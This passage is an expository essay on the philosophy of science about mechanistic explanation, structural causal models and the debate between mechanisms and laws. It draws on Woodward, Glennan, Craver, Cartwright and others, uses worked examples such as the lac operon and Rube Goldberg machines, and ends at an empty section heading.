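In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science held that to explain an event was to derive it from laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes how the philosophers now called the new mechanists came to reject this view after studying how scientists, especially biologists, work. Biologists seldom mention laws. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched journal article titles and found 302 with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none with both "law" and "protein synthesis".

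*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what those things do. For example, one neuron signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the second cell. If a diagram of a mechanism reads A → B → C, Machamer and colleagues want an activity for each arrow, and they think an explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name one. An arrow in a causal graph means only that one variable depends directly on another.

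In *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation* (1996), Glennan defined the mechanism behind a behaviour as a complex system whose parts produce that behaviour by interacting "according to direct causal laws". In 2002 he replaced the laws with generalisations about how a change in one part changes another, which brought his definition close to a set of structural equations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In the heart, the chambers contract and relax and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and these operations must happen in the right order.

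These definitions exclude some things that scientists would call mechanisms, such as the processes that produce sunspots, which have no function, and mechanisms that run only once. Glennan and others therefore adopted a minimal definition, under which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition depends almost entirely on the meaning of "responsible", most of which has to come from a theory of causation.

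### Woodward's four conditions

In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), Woodward used interventions to supply it. He proposed four conditions that a model must meet to be an acceptable model of a mechanism:

1. It describes an organised set of parts or components.
2. It describes each component's behaviour by a generalisation that is *invariant*, which means that the generalisation continues to hold under some interventions on the variables it relates.
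3. The generalisation for each component can change while the others stay the same.
4. It lets us work out how the overall output would change if somebody altered the input to a component, or the component itself.

Woodward's first example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block down the slope and friction resists, so its acceleration is g sin φ − μg cos φ, where g is the strength of gravity, φ is the angle of the slope and μ measures how rough the contact is. On a 30-degree slope on Earth, with μ at 0.3, the block accelerates at about 2.4 metres per second squared. Greasing the slope might lower μ to 0.1, which would raise the acceleration to about 4.1 without changing gravity. Moving the block and slope to the Moon would cut the acceleration to about 0.4. Friction would fall too, because the block would press less hard on the slope, but it would still be 0.3 times the pressing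 force.

The components in this example are two forces, which are hardly "entities" in Machamer and colleagues' sense, so Woodward's conditions are more permissive than the mechanists' definitions in that respect. But his conditions also require modularity, which the minimal definition omits. Woodward thinks this requirement matters most in psychology, where researchers draw boxes for capacities such as memory and attention and join them with arrows. They rarely have convincing evidence that one box could change without the others, which he takes as a reason to doubt that the diagrams show genuine mechanisms.

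### Opening up an input-output relation

Most of these conditions don't apply to a model with only one equation, such as "headache relief depends on taking aspirin". Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, describes how researchers move from such a model to a mechanism. They start with an input and an output, find variables that lie between the two, and check that each step is itself causal, meaning that intervening on one variable would change the next. These intermediate variables are called *mediators*, and statisticians have methods for estimating how much of an effect passes through them.

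One of Woodward's examples is a contraption in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book. The drawer pushes a golf ball off a platform, the ball pulls a string that releases a toy bus, and so on through thirteen steps. Someone who knows only that turning the handle turns the page will be baffled until they learn the intermediate steps.

Woodward thinks the steps give a deeper explanation mainly because each is usually more stable than the whole. If each of the thirteen steps works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the page turns only about 51% of the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Cutting one string breaks the connection between handle and page but leaves the other twelve steps intact. The opposite may be true in some organisms, whose embryos may develop normally even when individual links between their genes fail. Woodward suggests that researchers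 who find this may have missed other causes that keep development normal, and that such a system is less like a machine.

Biologists sometimes call a bare network of dependences a mechanism. Woodward discusses one example, a diagram of the genes that control early development in sea urchins. To draw it, Eric Davidson and colleagues disrupted one gene or signal at a time and recorded which other genes changed their activity. The arrows don't show how one gene affects another, yet Davidson's team described the result as an explanation in "mechanistic terms".

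### How bacteria switch on an enzyme

The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out how this happens. Without lactose, a protein called the repressor binds to the bacterium's DNA and blocks the cell from reading the genes for the enzymes. When lactose is present, the cell converts some of it into a related sugar, allolactose, which binds to the repressor and disables it. The cell can then read the genes and make the enzymes. Biologists call this arrangement of genes the *lac operon*.

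We can write the model with variables that are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Blocked := Repressor × (1 − Allolactose)

Enzymes := Genes × (1 − Blocked)

*Repressor* is 1 if the cell makes a working repressor, and *Genes* is 1 if it has working genes for the enzymes. In a normal bacterium both are 1, so the enzymes are present if and only if allolactose is present. A rival model, in which allolactose switches the genes on directly, has the single equation Enzymes := Genes × Allolactose. The two models predict the same results for normal bacteria, even if an experimenter adds or removes the sugar. Their predictions differ only for mutants that lack a working repressor.

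| Bacteria | Allolactose | Enzymes if allolactose disables a repressor | Enzymes if allolactose acts directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No | No |
| Normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No working repressor | No | Yes | No |
| No working repressor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mutants make the enzymes whether or not lactose is present, as Jacob and Monod's model predicts. Woodward describes a further experiment on bacteria that had neither a working repressor gene nor a working gene for one of the enzymes. When researchers introduced DNA with working versions of both, the cells made the enzyme for a while and then stopped. The obvious interpretation is that the cells took time to build up enough repressor to block the gene.

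Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe proposed that causes act by passing on a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum, as one billiard ball does when it strikes another. The lac operon is difficult for this view. Allolactose and the repressor may exchange energy when they bind, but the repressor then leaves the DNA, and its absence can't pass on energy. Philosophers call such cases *double prevention*, because the cause prevents something that would have prevented the effect. This difficulty doesn't arise on the intervention account, where allolactose is a cause because adding or removing it changes whether the cell makes enzymes.

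A defender of energy transfer might argue that allolactose causes enzyme production because a chain of steps in the cell connects the two, and each step involves ordinary physical contact. Woodward answers that the first member of a causal chain isn't always a cause of the last. In a familiar example, enemies push a boulder towards a walker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but few people would say that the walker survived because of the boulder. The defender might instead say that allolactose only removes an obstacle and isn't strictly a cause. But an obstacle is something without which the effect would have occurred, so this answer relies on the same counterfactuals that Woodward uses.

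The difference between producing an effect and removing an obstacle is still real. A single equation from allolactose to enzymes can't represent it, but the two-equation model can, through the variable *Blocked*.

### An outcome's history and a system's workings

If bacteria are making enzymes an hour after someone added lactose to their dish, the lactose explains the enzymes. This is an *etiological* explanation, which gives an outcome's causal history. The repressor and the genes explain why the bacteria can respond to lactose at all. That explanation is *constitutive* because it describes the inner workings of a system. The distinction comes from Salmon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a balloon that expands because someone heated it, and also because its molecules move faster and strike the rubber harder.

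A structural causal model suits etiological explanations, since its arrows run from earlier causes to later effects. It suits constitutive explanations less well, because a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. In a simple gas, for example, having a certain average molecular energy is the same as having a certain temperature. To test an arrow from the energy to the temperature, one would have to change the energy and see whether the temperature followed, but nobody could set one while holding the other fixed.

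In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. One must be able to change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and to change the part by intervening on the whole. For example, damaging a heart valve makes the heart pump less well, and making the heart pump faster makes the valve open and shut more often. Critics objected that speeding up the pumping already involves changing what the valve does, so the change in the valve is not a separate effect.

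Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich revised the idea in 2021. On their account, a part belongs to the mechanism if its activity lies causally between the system's inputs and outputs. For example, blood enters the heart, the valve opens, and blood leaves. Each step is linked to the next by ordinary causation, so a structural model can represent the sequence.

### Menzies' proposal and Cartwright's kite

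Peter Menzies had made a similar proposal in 2012. He thought Craver's theory left unclear what makes something an activity and how a mechanism's organisation explains what it does, and that structural equations could clarify both. On his account, pushing, binding and blocking count as causal because the equations that describe them hold under intervention. The mechanism behind an input-output relation contains every variable on a path from the input to the output. To explain the relation, one substitutes each equation into the next until only the input and output remain. In the boulder case, the substitution shows that the walker survives whether or not the enemies push the boulder, so Menzies doesn't count that sequence as a mechanism.

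Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, answers with another contraption, a pencil sharpener designed by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. To sharpen a pencil, she flies a kite. The kite pulls open a door, moths escape through it and eat a flannel shirt, and the lighter shirt lets a shoe drop onto a switch. After several more steps, a cage lifts and a woodpecker pecks the pencil sharp. Each step gets an equation of the kind Menzies wants:

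Door := Kite

Moths := Door

Shirt := Moths

and so on down to the pencil. Substitution gives the result that the pencil is sharp if and only if the kite flies.

We can use the equations to work out that no pencils will get sharpened if somebody holds the door shut, and that lifting the cage by hand will sharpen them if there is no wind. But one day the kite flew and the door stayed closed because a pulley had split, although nobody had interfered with the door. The equations don't include the pulleys, or the string that runs under one pulley and over another before it reaches the door, and many other machines would satisfy the same equations. Cartwright concludes that a mechanism has two tiers, an underlying arrangement of parts and the causal relations that the arrangement makes possible, and that Menzies' equations describe only the causal relations.

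Cartwright considers two ways to put everything into the equations. The first is to add a variable that is 1 when the machine is intact and 0 otherwise, and to multiply every cause by it. The second is to build the arrangement into the variables, so that *Kite* means "a kite attached to a string that runs under a low pulley and over a high one is flying". She allows that both work formally and that there is no fact of the matter about which is right. But we still have to know about the pulleys to write either version. There may also be no well-defined probability that anyone will build a machine of a given design, in which case "the machine is intact" can't be an ordinary random variable.

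Cartwright thinks that the mistake has practical consequences. Government clearinghouses publish lists of policies that "work", based on good trials in a few places. A trial of kite flying in her study would show that it sharpens pencils, and people elsewhere would then fly kites to no effect. Whether a policy works in a new town depends on whether the town has the right underlying arrangement, and the trial doesn't identify that arrangement.

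Her objection counts against Menzies' claim that the equations supply the organisation of a mechanism, but it counts less against Woodward, whose fourth condition concerns how the output would vary if the components themselves changed. A model of the pencil sharpener would need to include the pulleys to meet that condition. In *Mechanisms revisited* (2011), Woodward also argues that information about what depends on what should come with information about where and when. If the golf ball and the toy bus in the page-turning contraption changed places, the page would not turn. But he does not accept that facts about shape and position could replace facts about dependence.

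Cartwright admits that her account is incomplete because it doesn't explain in general how an arrangement of parts gives rise to the causal relations. One can derive these relations in a few cases. For example, the behaviour of a system of masses follows from the known force with which each mass attracts the others and the known rule for adding those forces. She knows of no such derivation for toasters or for cameras meant to reduce car crime.

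### Joining models at two levels

If the pulley matters, a natural remedy is to build a second, more detailed model and connect it to the first. Casini, Illari and colleagues (2011) do this with *recursive Bayesian networks* in *Models for prediction, explanation and control*. A Bayesian network is a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In a recursive one, the values of a variable can be networks. For example, a model of a weather station might have a variable for the state of the barometer. Its value "working" would stand for a small network in which the force on the spring moves the needle, and "jammed" for one in which it doesn't. Casini and colleagues apply the method to cancer, with clinical variables at the upper level and the process by which a cell destroys itself at the lower level.

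In *A Formal Framework for Representing Mechanisms?*, Alexander Gebharter objected that recursive Bayesian networks don't properly represent how the parts inside a mechanism interact with things outside it, or how intervening on a part changes what the whole does. He proposed opening up arrows instead of variables, so that the arrow from air pressure to a barometer's reading becomes a path from the pressure through the force on the spring to the needle. In *Another problem with RBN models of mechanisms* (2016), he added that the recommended way of calculating the effects of interventions in recursive networks leads to absurd results if one assumes *faithfulness*. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, and never because two influences happen to cancel. *How to Model Mechanistic Hierarchies* (2022) defends recursive networks against Gebharter's criticism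 and argues that they represent the levels of a mechanism better. Opening up arrows fits Woodward's method of finding intermediate steps, though opening up variables seems more natural when the question is whether a whole device works.

Neither method settles when a coarse model and a detailed one agree. Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues gave a condition for this in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Let τ be a rule that turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, for example by adding up several quantities. Let ω be a rule that matches each permitted intervention i on the detailed model with an intervention on the coarse one. The models are consistent if, for every permitted i,

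τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising first and then making the matching intervention in the coarse model.

Suppose the bracket workshop makes steel and brass brackets, and each kind takes three screws. The detailed model is Screws := 3 × Steel + 3 × Brass, and the coarse model is Screws := 3 × Brackets, where Brackets is the total. The workshop uses 30 screws whether the manager orders four steel brackets and six brass ones or ten steel ones. The coarse model gives 30 in both cases because the total is ten, so the two models agree.

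Now suppose that a steel bracket takes two screws and a brass one takes four. Four steel and six brass brackets need 32 screws, while ten steel brackets need only 20, so no equation that uses only the total number of brackets can fit both orders. Such an equation works again if the manager always orders the two kinds in equal numbers, since five of each need 30 screws. Total cholesterol is a standard real example. It adds together types of cholesterol that have different relations to heart disease, so the effect of changing the total depends on which type changes.

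Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019) that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Because it compares probabilities, a modeller can sometimes make two quite different sets of equations agree by choosing convenient probabilities for the exogenous variables. Beckers and Halpern require agreement for all choices of those probabilities, and they derive the matching of interventions from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. In the cases they consider most natural, each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, as Brackets summarises Steel and Brass.

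These tools let us add Cartwright's pulleys as variables in a detailed model and check that the equations for the kite and door follow from it. The detailed model has its own equations, such as one for how the string moves when the pulley turns, and these hold only because of how the string and pulley are made. A third model could describe how they are made, and further models could add still finer detail.

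### Which comes first, causes or mechanisms?

Whether this descent ends matters to a dispute between Glennan and Woodward. In 1996 Glennan proposed that two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them, except in fundamental physics. Woodward thinks causation is the more basic notion, and that a mechanism is a set of causal relations that meet further conditions.

Glennan's proposal seems circular because it defines causation in terms of mechanisms, whose parts interact, and to interact is to affect one another. Glennan (2010), in *Mechanisms*, replies that each interaction has its own mechanism at a lower level. One neuron stimulates another because of what happens at the synapse between them, and the synapse works because of how its molecules and ion channels behave. Each explanation relies on facts about smaller parts and never on the claim being explained.

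This reply shows that the individual explanations aren't circular, but it doesn't solve the problem with the definition. Unless every mechanism contains further mechanisms without end, some interactions have no mechanism. Glennan's example is two particles attracting each other in a world that obeys Newton's laws. If the attraction is causal, then some causation doesn't consist in mechanisms, and all higher-level causation depends on it. This objection doesn't rule out the narrower claim that every causal relation outside fundamental physics holds because of some mechanism.

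Machamer and colleagues avoid circularity by treating activities as basic. They follow Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that the word "cause" gets its meaning from more specific verbs such as "scrape", "push" and "burn". Glennan objects that calling activities "productive" merely replaces "cause" with a synonym. Cartwright, who also follows Anscombe, doubts that the verbs share anything that could be defined. *Mechanist Explanation* instead answers the charge of circularity by appealing to causal laws, extending Salmon's and Dowe's work.

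Woodward's account doesn't define causation in non-causal terms either, as he acknowledges, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Glennan raises a further objection with an example like this. Suppose you flip a switch and a light comes on. You can test whether the switch controls the light by flipping it at other times, but the wiring, not what happens at other times, made the light depend on the switch on this occasion. Stathis Psillos has suggested that laws of nature make such counterfactuals true. Glennan replies that, on the theory of laws Psillos favours, laws summarise everything that happens in the universe, so a truth about one light would depend on events far away.

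Woodward and Glennan can both be right about the lamp, because Woodward explains what it means for the light to depend on the switch and Glennan explains why it does. Woodward's account allows the wiring to be the reason, and Glennan says that their views don't really conflict here. But describing what the wiring does requires saying how the current would change if the switch were open, which is a claim about an intervention. Woodward is therefore right about the order of definition, even if every switch has a mechanism behind it. Glennan also grants that experimenters can often be reasonably certain that one thing affects another without knowing anything about the mechanism connecting them.

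## How do causal mechanisms differ from laws and regularities?

Philosophers have traditionally required a law of nature to hold everywhere and without exception. A regularity is a pattern in what actually happens, and it may exist without any causal connection, as with barometer readings and storms. A mechanism in a causal model supports counterfactuals about interventions, which a mere regularity does not, but it needn't be universal like a traditional law. For example, a structural equation may hold for only one make of barometer, and only while the barometer is intact. Woodward argues that such mechanisms can explain even where there are no laws. Critics reply that mechanisms themselves depend on regularities or laws. This dispute is partly, but not entirely, about what to call a law.

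### Deriving an outcome from laws

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the law-based view of explanation, which the new mechanists later rejected, its standard form in 1948. On their account, the outcome follows from laws of nature together with particular conditions. One of Hempel's examples is slush on a pavement that stays liquid during a frost because someone has sprinkled salt on it. With some figures added, the explanation looks like this:

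- Law: water with enough salt dissolved in it stays liquid at −5 °C.
- Conditions: the slush contained that much salt, and the temperature was −5 °C.
- Outcome: the slush stayed liquid.

Hempel and Oppenheim required that the outcome follow logically from the premises, that the derivation depend on a law, and that the premises be testable and true. Hempel later also allowed statistical laws that make an outcome highly probable. Philosophers call this the *covering-law account*. Its central idea is that an explanation shows why we should have expected the outcome.

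The best-known counterexample is a flagpole, which Sylvain Bromberger introduced in the 1960s. Suppose a 10-metre pole stands on level ground and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This derivation explains the length of the shadow. But we can also multiply the shadow's length by tan 30° to derive the pole's height. The reversed derivation uses the same law and equally true conditions, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow rather than because somebody built it that way.

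A structural equation avoids the problem because it works in one direction only:

Shadow := Height / tan(Angle)

A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip wouldn't shorten the pole. Requiring the conditions to come before the outcome wouldn't be enough to defend the covering-law account, because a barometer drops before a storm without causing it.

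Woodward (2000) discusses another counterexample, from Wesley Salmon, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. Mr Jones regularly takes them, so it follows that he won't become pregnant. Everything in this argument is true, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome.

### Railton and Salmon add the mechanism

A derivation that cites the right cause may still leave the listener unsatisfied. Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, reports Ernan McMullin's point about the salt. If the person who spread it asks why the snow melted, saying that salt always melts snow is a weak answer, because they want to know how it does so. Where ice and water meet, some molecules are always leaving the ice while others join it. Dissolved salt slows the joining but not the leaving, so the ice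 shrinks.

Peter Railton argued in 1978 that we can derive an event from a law and still not know how or why it happened, and that an explanation must also include an account of the mechanism. His main example was a uranium nucleus that emits a particle. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so the chance that a given nucleus will decay in a given hour is less than two in a hundred trillion. Hempel's statistical model can't explain the decay, because it requires the event to have been highly probable. Railton's explanation derives the tiny probability from the physics of how a particle escapes from a nucleus, and then adds that this nucleus did decay. His account still relied on laws, since he thought of a mechanism as a network of connections governed by laws.

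In a 1984 book, Salmon gave laws a smaller role. He thought that we explain an event by finding its place among the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A genuine causal process can carry a mark, as when a beam of white light passes through red glass and stays red afterwards. The spot that a rotating searchlight casts on a wall is not such a process, because holding red glass against the wall at one point doesn't make the spot red further along.

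Salmon's account rules out explaining the pole's height by its shadow, since no process from the shadow determines that height. But it also has difficulty with the accepted explanation of the shadow by the pole. A shadow is a place that light fails to reach, so no process carries anything from the pole to it. The pole matters because it stops light that would otherwise have reached the ground. The lac operon raised the same difficulty for theories of energy transfer, and in both cases the natural way to describe the cause is to say what would have happened without the obstacle.

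### Invariance in place of law

*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) bases explanation on such counterfactuals. An explanation must show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. Mr Jones's pills fail this test because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. The shadow fails it because changing its length wouldn't have changed the pole. Woodward considers the test sufficient as well as necessary, so a generalisation that passes it can explain an outcome even if it isn't a law.

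What such a generalisation needs is invariance under some interventions on its variables. Woodward's example is the friction that slowed the sliding block. The same formula applies to a crate on a level floor, where friction is proportional to the force that presses the surfaces together, known as the normal force:

Friction := μ × Normal force

Suppose μ is 0.3 for this crate and floor. If the crate presses on the floor with 200 newtons, friction is 60 newtons. If somebody adds boxes until it presses with 400 newtons, friction rises to 120 newtons. The equation holds over a range of such changes but not all of them, because a heavy enough load would damage the surfaces. It also fails if someone greases the floor or rubs it with sandpaper.

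One could also treat μ as a variable, and the equation would then still hold after the surface is greased. But μ results from many complicated forces between the surfaces, and physicists can't in general calculate it from fundamental theory. Woodward notes that his textbook describes the friction formula as an approximate "empirical relationship" and does not call it a law.

The formula still explains why the loaded crate is hard to push. Friction is 120 newtons because the crate presses on the floor with a force of 400 newtons, and it would have been 60 newtons if the crate had pressed with 200. These figures would be wrong for a greased floor, but this floor has no grease on it.

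To test whether a generalisation is invariant, we have to change one of the things it relates, not just the background. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would have remained true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had a different leader, but these are background changes. Putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime, so the generalisation isn't invariant. If pennies did turn into dimes there, the generalisation would be invariant, even though it mentions one man and one day.

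Invariance also comes in degrees. Haavelmo gave the example of a driver who measures how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on how far the accelerator is pressed. Pressing the pedal changes the speed, so Woodward thinks the relation explains why the car is going at 60 rather than 40. But the explanation is shallow, because a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug would change the relation. The principles that govern the engine's parts hold under all of these changes and can be used to answer many more questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different. So on Woodward's account, knowing more of the mechanism gives a better explanation, although the relation between pedal and speed already gives a modest one.

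A regularity can last a long time without being invariant under intervention. From the middle of the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, many Western countries had lower unemployment when inflation was higher, a relation called the Phillips curve. Robert Lucas argued that governments couldn't use it to create jobs, because if a government deliberately raised inflation, employers and workers would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to its earlier level. Economists could debate whether the relation would survive such a policy without asking whether it was a law of nature.

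### What a structural equation shares with a law, and what it lacks

Philosophers often say that laws support counterfactuals and accidental truths don't. Structural equations support them too, but this criterion is too broad. Woodward adapts an example about a museum that hangs all its paintings by Sisley in room 18. A guide who points to a painting in room 17 can correctly infer from this policy, "If this were a Sisley, it would be in room 18." But if a thief carried a Sisley into room 17, it would not move to room 18. The generalisation supports a counterfactual about what to infer, but not one about what an intervention would do.

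With this distinction, being universal and describing the effect of a change turn out to be separate properties:

| Generalisation | Does it hold everywhere, without exception? | Does it describe the effect of a change? |
|---|---|---|
| No material object accelerates from below the speed of light to above it | Yes | No |
| Newton's law of gravitation | No, it fails in strong gravity and at very high speeds | Yes |
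| Friction is 0.3 times the normal force | No, it fails on a greased floor | Yes |
| All the museum's Sisleys hang in room 18 | No | No |

Woodward concludes that the statement about the speed of light, although a law, doesn't explain why a particular object moves more slowly than light, because it doesn't identify anything that would have made the object go faster. Many physicists would probably accept the law as an explanation, so one could reasonably reject this consequence of his theory.

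A structural equation doesn't need wide scope, which means it doesn't have to apply to many actual systems. Suppose that only one spring in the universe pulled back with a force proportional to how far someone stretched it. The equation for that force could still be invariant, meaning that it would hold if we stretched the spring to many different lengths, and we could use it to explain the spring's pull. Discovering a million similar springs on another planet wouldn't help us understand this one any better.

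A structural equation can have exceptions. A traditional philosopher may want to write them into the equation, saying that friction is 0.3 times the normal force unless the floor is greasy, the surfaces are damaged and so on. Woodward objects that people often use a generalisation successfully without knowing where it stops holding. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each gene of a pair has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg cell. A gene for taillessness in house mice breaks this rule, and biologists have to discover such exceptions case by case. They can still use the rule for genes that they know follow it.

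Even when we know a law's exceptions, adding them to the law may not improve its explanations. Physicists expect general relativity to fail at extremely short distances, below the Planck length. Restricting the theory to distances above that length might make it exceptionless, but it wouldn't explain the bending of starlight any better, because the restriction adds no information about what happens at shorter distances.

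The equation for a spring still differs from a law such as Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Heating the spring, cutting it or stretching it clumsily can make its equation fail, and nobody can list everything that might. Maxwell's equations, within their range, hold however someone moves the charges. Woodward regards this as a difference of degree. Someone who agrees that the spring's equation explains because it is invariant, but wants to call it a law, disagrees with him only about the word. But many who call such equations laws also mean that they explain only because some exceptionless law underlies them, which is a substantive claim that Woodward rejects.

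### Do mechanisms depend on regularities?

Leuridan agrees with the new mechanists that biology has few if any strict laws, but denies that mechanisms can replace every kind of law. He adopts Sandra Mitchell's notion of a *pragmatic law*, a generalisation that describes a pattern stable enough for people to use in predicting, explaining or manipulating things. The pattern can be weak. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 supplied with cleaner water. Even if each death was in a different house, more than 99% of the houses with polluted water had no deaths, but the difference between the two rates was enough to justify changing the water.

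According to Leuridan, every mechanism in the biologists' sense depends on regularities at two levels. The mechanism as a whole must behave in a stable way, and so must enough of its parts, since a heart whose valves opened at random would be unlikely to pump. A model that describes the mechanism must therefore include pragmatic laws. Regularities may not all depend on mechanisms, however, because there could be basic regularities with no mechanism beneath them. Leuridan adds that focusing on mechanisms can hide general patterns. For example, ants, bees and wasps all divide labour within their colonies, but each kind does so by a different mechanism.

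Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply that the weaker part of this is true but uninteresting. No mechanist denies that biologists look for stable patterns and rely on them. Leuridan also limits his claim to mechanisms that he defines as producing stable behaviour, so they trivially do. The argument about random parts shows only that stable behaviour would be unlikely, not impossible, without stable parts.

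Craver and Kaiser think that Leuridan has left out what makes patterns stable. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan studied inheritance in laboratory fruit flies and expected his results to apply to other animals. A good reason to expect this is that other animals have similar chromosomes, which copy themselves and exchange pieces in similar ways. Calling the pattern stable doesn't provide a reason, because it only repeats that the pattern extends to new cases. Daniel Steel has developed a method in which researchers compare the mechanisms in two species at the steps where they are most likely to differ. The fewer differences they find there, the safer it is to apply a result from one species to the other.

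The two sides also disagree about unreliable mechanisms. The mechanism by which a nerve cell releases its signalling chemicals fails more often than it works. Jim Bogen took this as evidence that causes don't require regularities. Leuridan answers that a low probability can still be a regularity. Craver and Kaiser object that a mechanism that worked once in a million tries would then count as regular. They all agree about how often the cells release their chemicals, so the dispute is about the meaning of "regularity". Craver and Kaiser say much the same about "law", arguing that whether biology's stable patterns count as laws depends on what one requires of a law.

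Whether a mechanism can operate only once is a substantive question. An epidemiologist may want to know how AIDS first reached South Korea, and an archaeologist how people in North America began to grow maize. Stuart Glennan gives the example of a boy hitting a baseball, which bounces off a tree and breaks a window. Leuridan accepts that a cause may produce an effect in a way that never happens again, but he classes this as a sequence of events, different in kind from the stable systems biologists study. Craver and Kaiser consider it an extreme case of the same thing. They ask us to imagine a universe that contains only two billiard balls, which collide once and never meet again. One ball really does seem to change the other's path, whether or not anything similar ever happens.

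Structural equations can describe such cases. Given how the ball flew and where the tree stood, we can write an equation in which the window breaks if the boy hits the ball and stays whole if he doesn't. The equation describes what would have happened on that occasion, so invariance doesn't depend on repetition. Without repetition, though, it is much harder to find out whether an equation is true.

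### Elster's unpredictable mechanisms

The social scientist Jon Elster treats mechanisms as nearly the opposite of laws. He understands a law as a statement that, under certain conditions, a cause always produces its effect. A mechanism, for him, is a familiar causal pattern that we can recognise after the fact but can't predict, because we don't know what triggers it or what its overall effect will be. For example, some children of alcoholics drink heavily because they copy their parents, and others never drink because they have seen what alcohol does. Proverbs often come in similar opposing pairs, such as "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "out of sight, out of mind".

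Elster describes two sources of unpredictability. Sometimes we don't know which of two mechanisms will operate, as with the children of alcoholics. In other cases both operate at once and we don't know which is stronger. For example, a higher income tax gives people a reason to work less, because they keep less of what they earn from an extra hour, but also a reason to work more, because it makes them poorer.

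This way of explaining is risky because it can account for either result. If the child drinks, we say that she copied her father, and if she doesn't, we say that she reacted against him. The explanation therefore needs further support, such as what the child said about her father at the time. With that support, it can meet Woodward's test, because if she really was reacting against him, she might well have drunk if he had been sober.

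Elster's contrast between mechanisms and laws comes partly from his strict definition of a law, since many of his patterns could be pragmatic laws in Mitchell's sense. But his claim that social scientists often don't know the triggers, and perhaps never will, is about people and doesn't depend on that definition. In a structural equation, the unknown triggers would go into the noise term. The equation could then be true of each child but of little use for predicting what any one of them will do.

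### Cartwright on arrangements and laws

Cartwright argued in 1999 that the regular behaviour scientists record as laws comes from what she calls *nomological machines*. These are arrangements of parts that are stable enough, in stable enough surroundings, to produce regular behaviour when they run repeatedly. The solar system is an example. Planets move in ellipses because each is near a much heavier sun and far from other large bodies. Kepler's law of elliptical orbits holds only as long as this arrangement lasts.

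Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2020), in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, argue that many good mechanistic explanations of regular behaviour are covering-law explanations, which derive the behaviour from laws together with particular conditions. The conditions describe the parts and their arrangement. For a planet's orbit, they are the masses of the sun and the planet, the distance between them and the planet's velocity. The laws are that force equals mass times acceleration and that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the orbit is an ellipse. The parts, arranged in this way, produce the orbit, and the laws explain why they do.

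A lever shows how a structural equation can come from a law and an arrangement. Cartwright and colleagues point out that a strong branch becomes a lever when someone balances it over a rock. The law of the lever says that force times distance from the rock is the same on both sides. Suppose that the branch is 2 metres long and the rock is half a metre from the load. Pushing down on the far end with 100 newtons then lifts the load with 300:

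Lift := 3 × Push

If someone moves the rock to the middle of the branch, the equation becomes Lift := Push. The law of the lever is the same in both cases and also applies to seesaws, but each structural equation holds for only one placement of the rock and would change if the rock slipped.

Cartwright and colleagues find the same pattern in one of the new mechanists' standard examples, how a signal travels along a nerve cell. Gates in the cell's wall open and let in charged sodium ions. This changes the voltage across the wall nearby, which opens the next gate. Students learn the order of these steps, but the general laws of electricity and diffusion explain why the ions move as they do. If the cell were a different shape, the same laws would produce a different signal.

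Craver and Kaiser disagree. They say that a model explains because it correctly represents the causes, and that it may be a labelled diagram with no general statements. Cartwright and colleagues ask why anyone should believe that parts arranged as in the diagram would do what it shows. Their usual answer is that general principles, known from elsewhere, imply it. The flagpole example doesn't refute their view, because they claim only that many mechanistic explanations are derivations from laws, not that every derivation from laws explains.

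Much of this disagreement is verbal too. Cartwright and colleagues let "law" cover everything from exact physical laws to Mitchell's pragmatic ones, and few mechanists would deny that laws in this broad sense can describe how the parts of a cell behave. The remaining question is whether the parts follow principles that also hold outside the mechanism. Ions do, and we can check this by studying them in salt water. Cartwright and colleagues allow that some parts may behave inside a mechanism in ways that no outside principle covers. We could then describe and test that behaviour, but not derive it from anything more general.

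### What makes the counterfactuals true?

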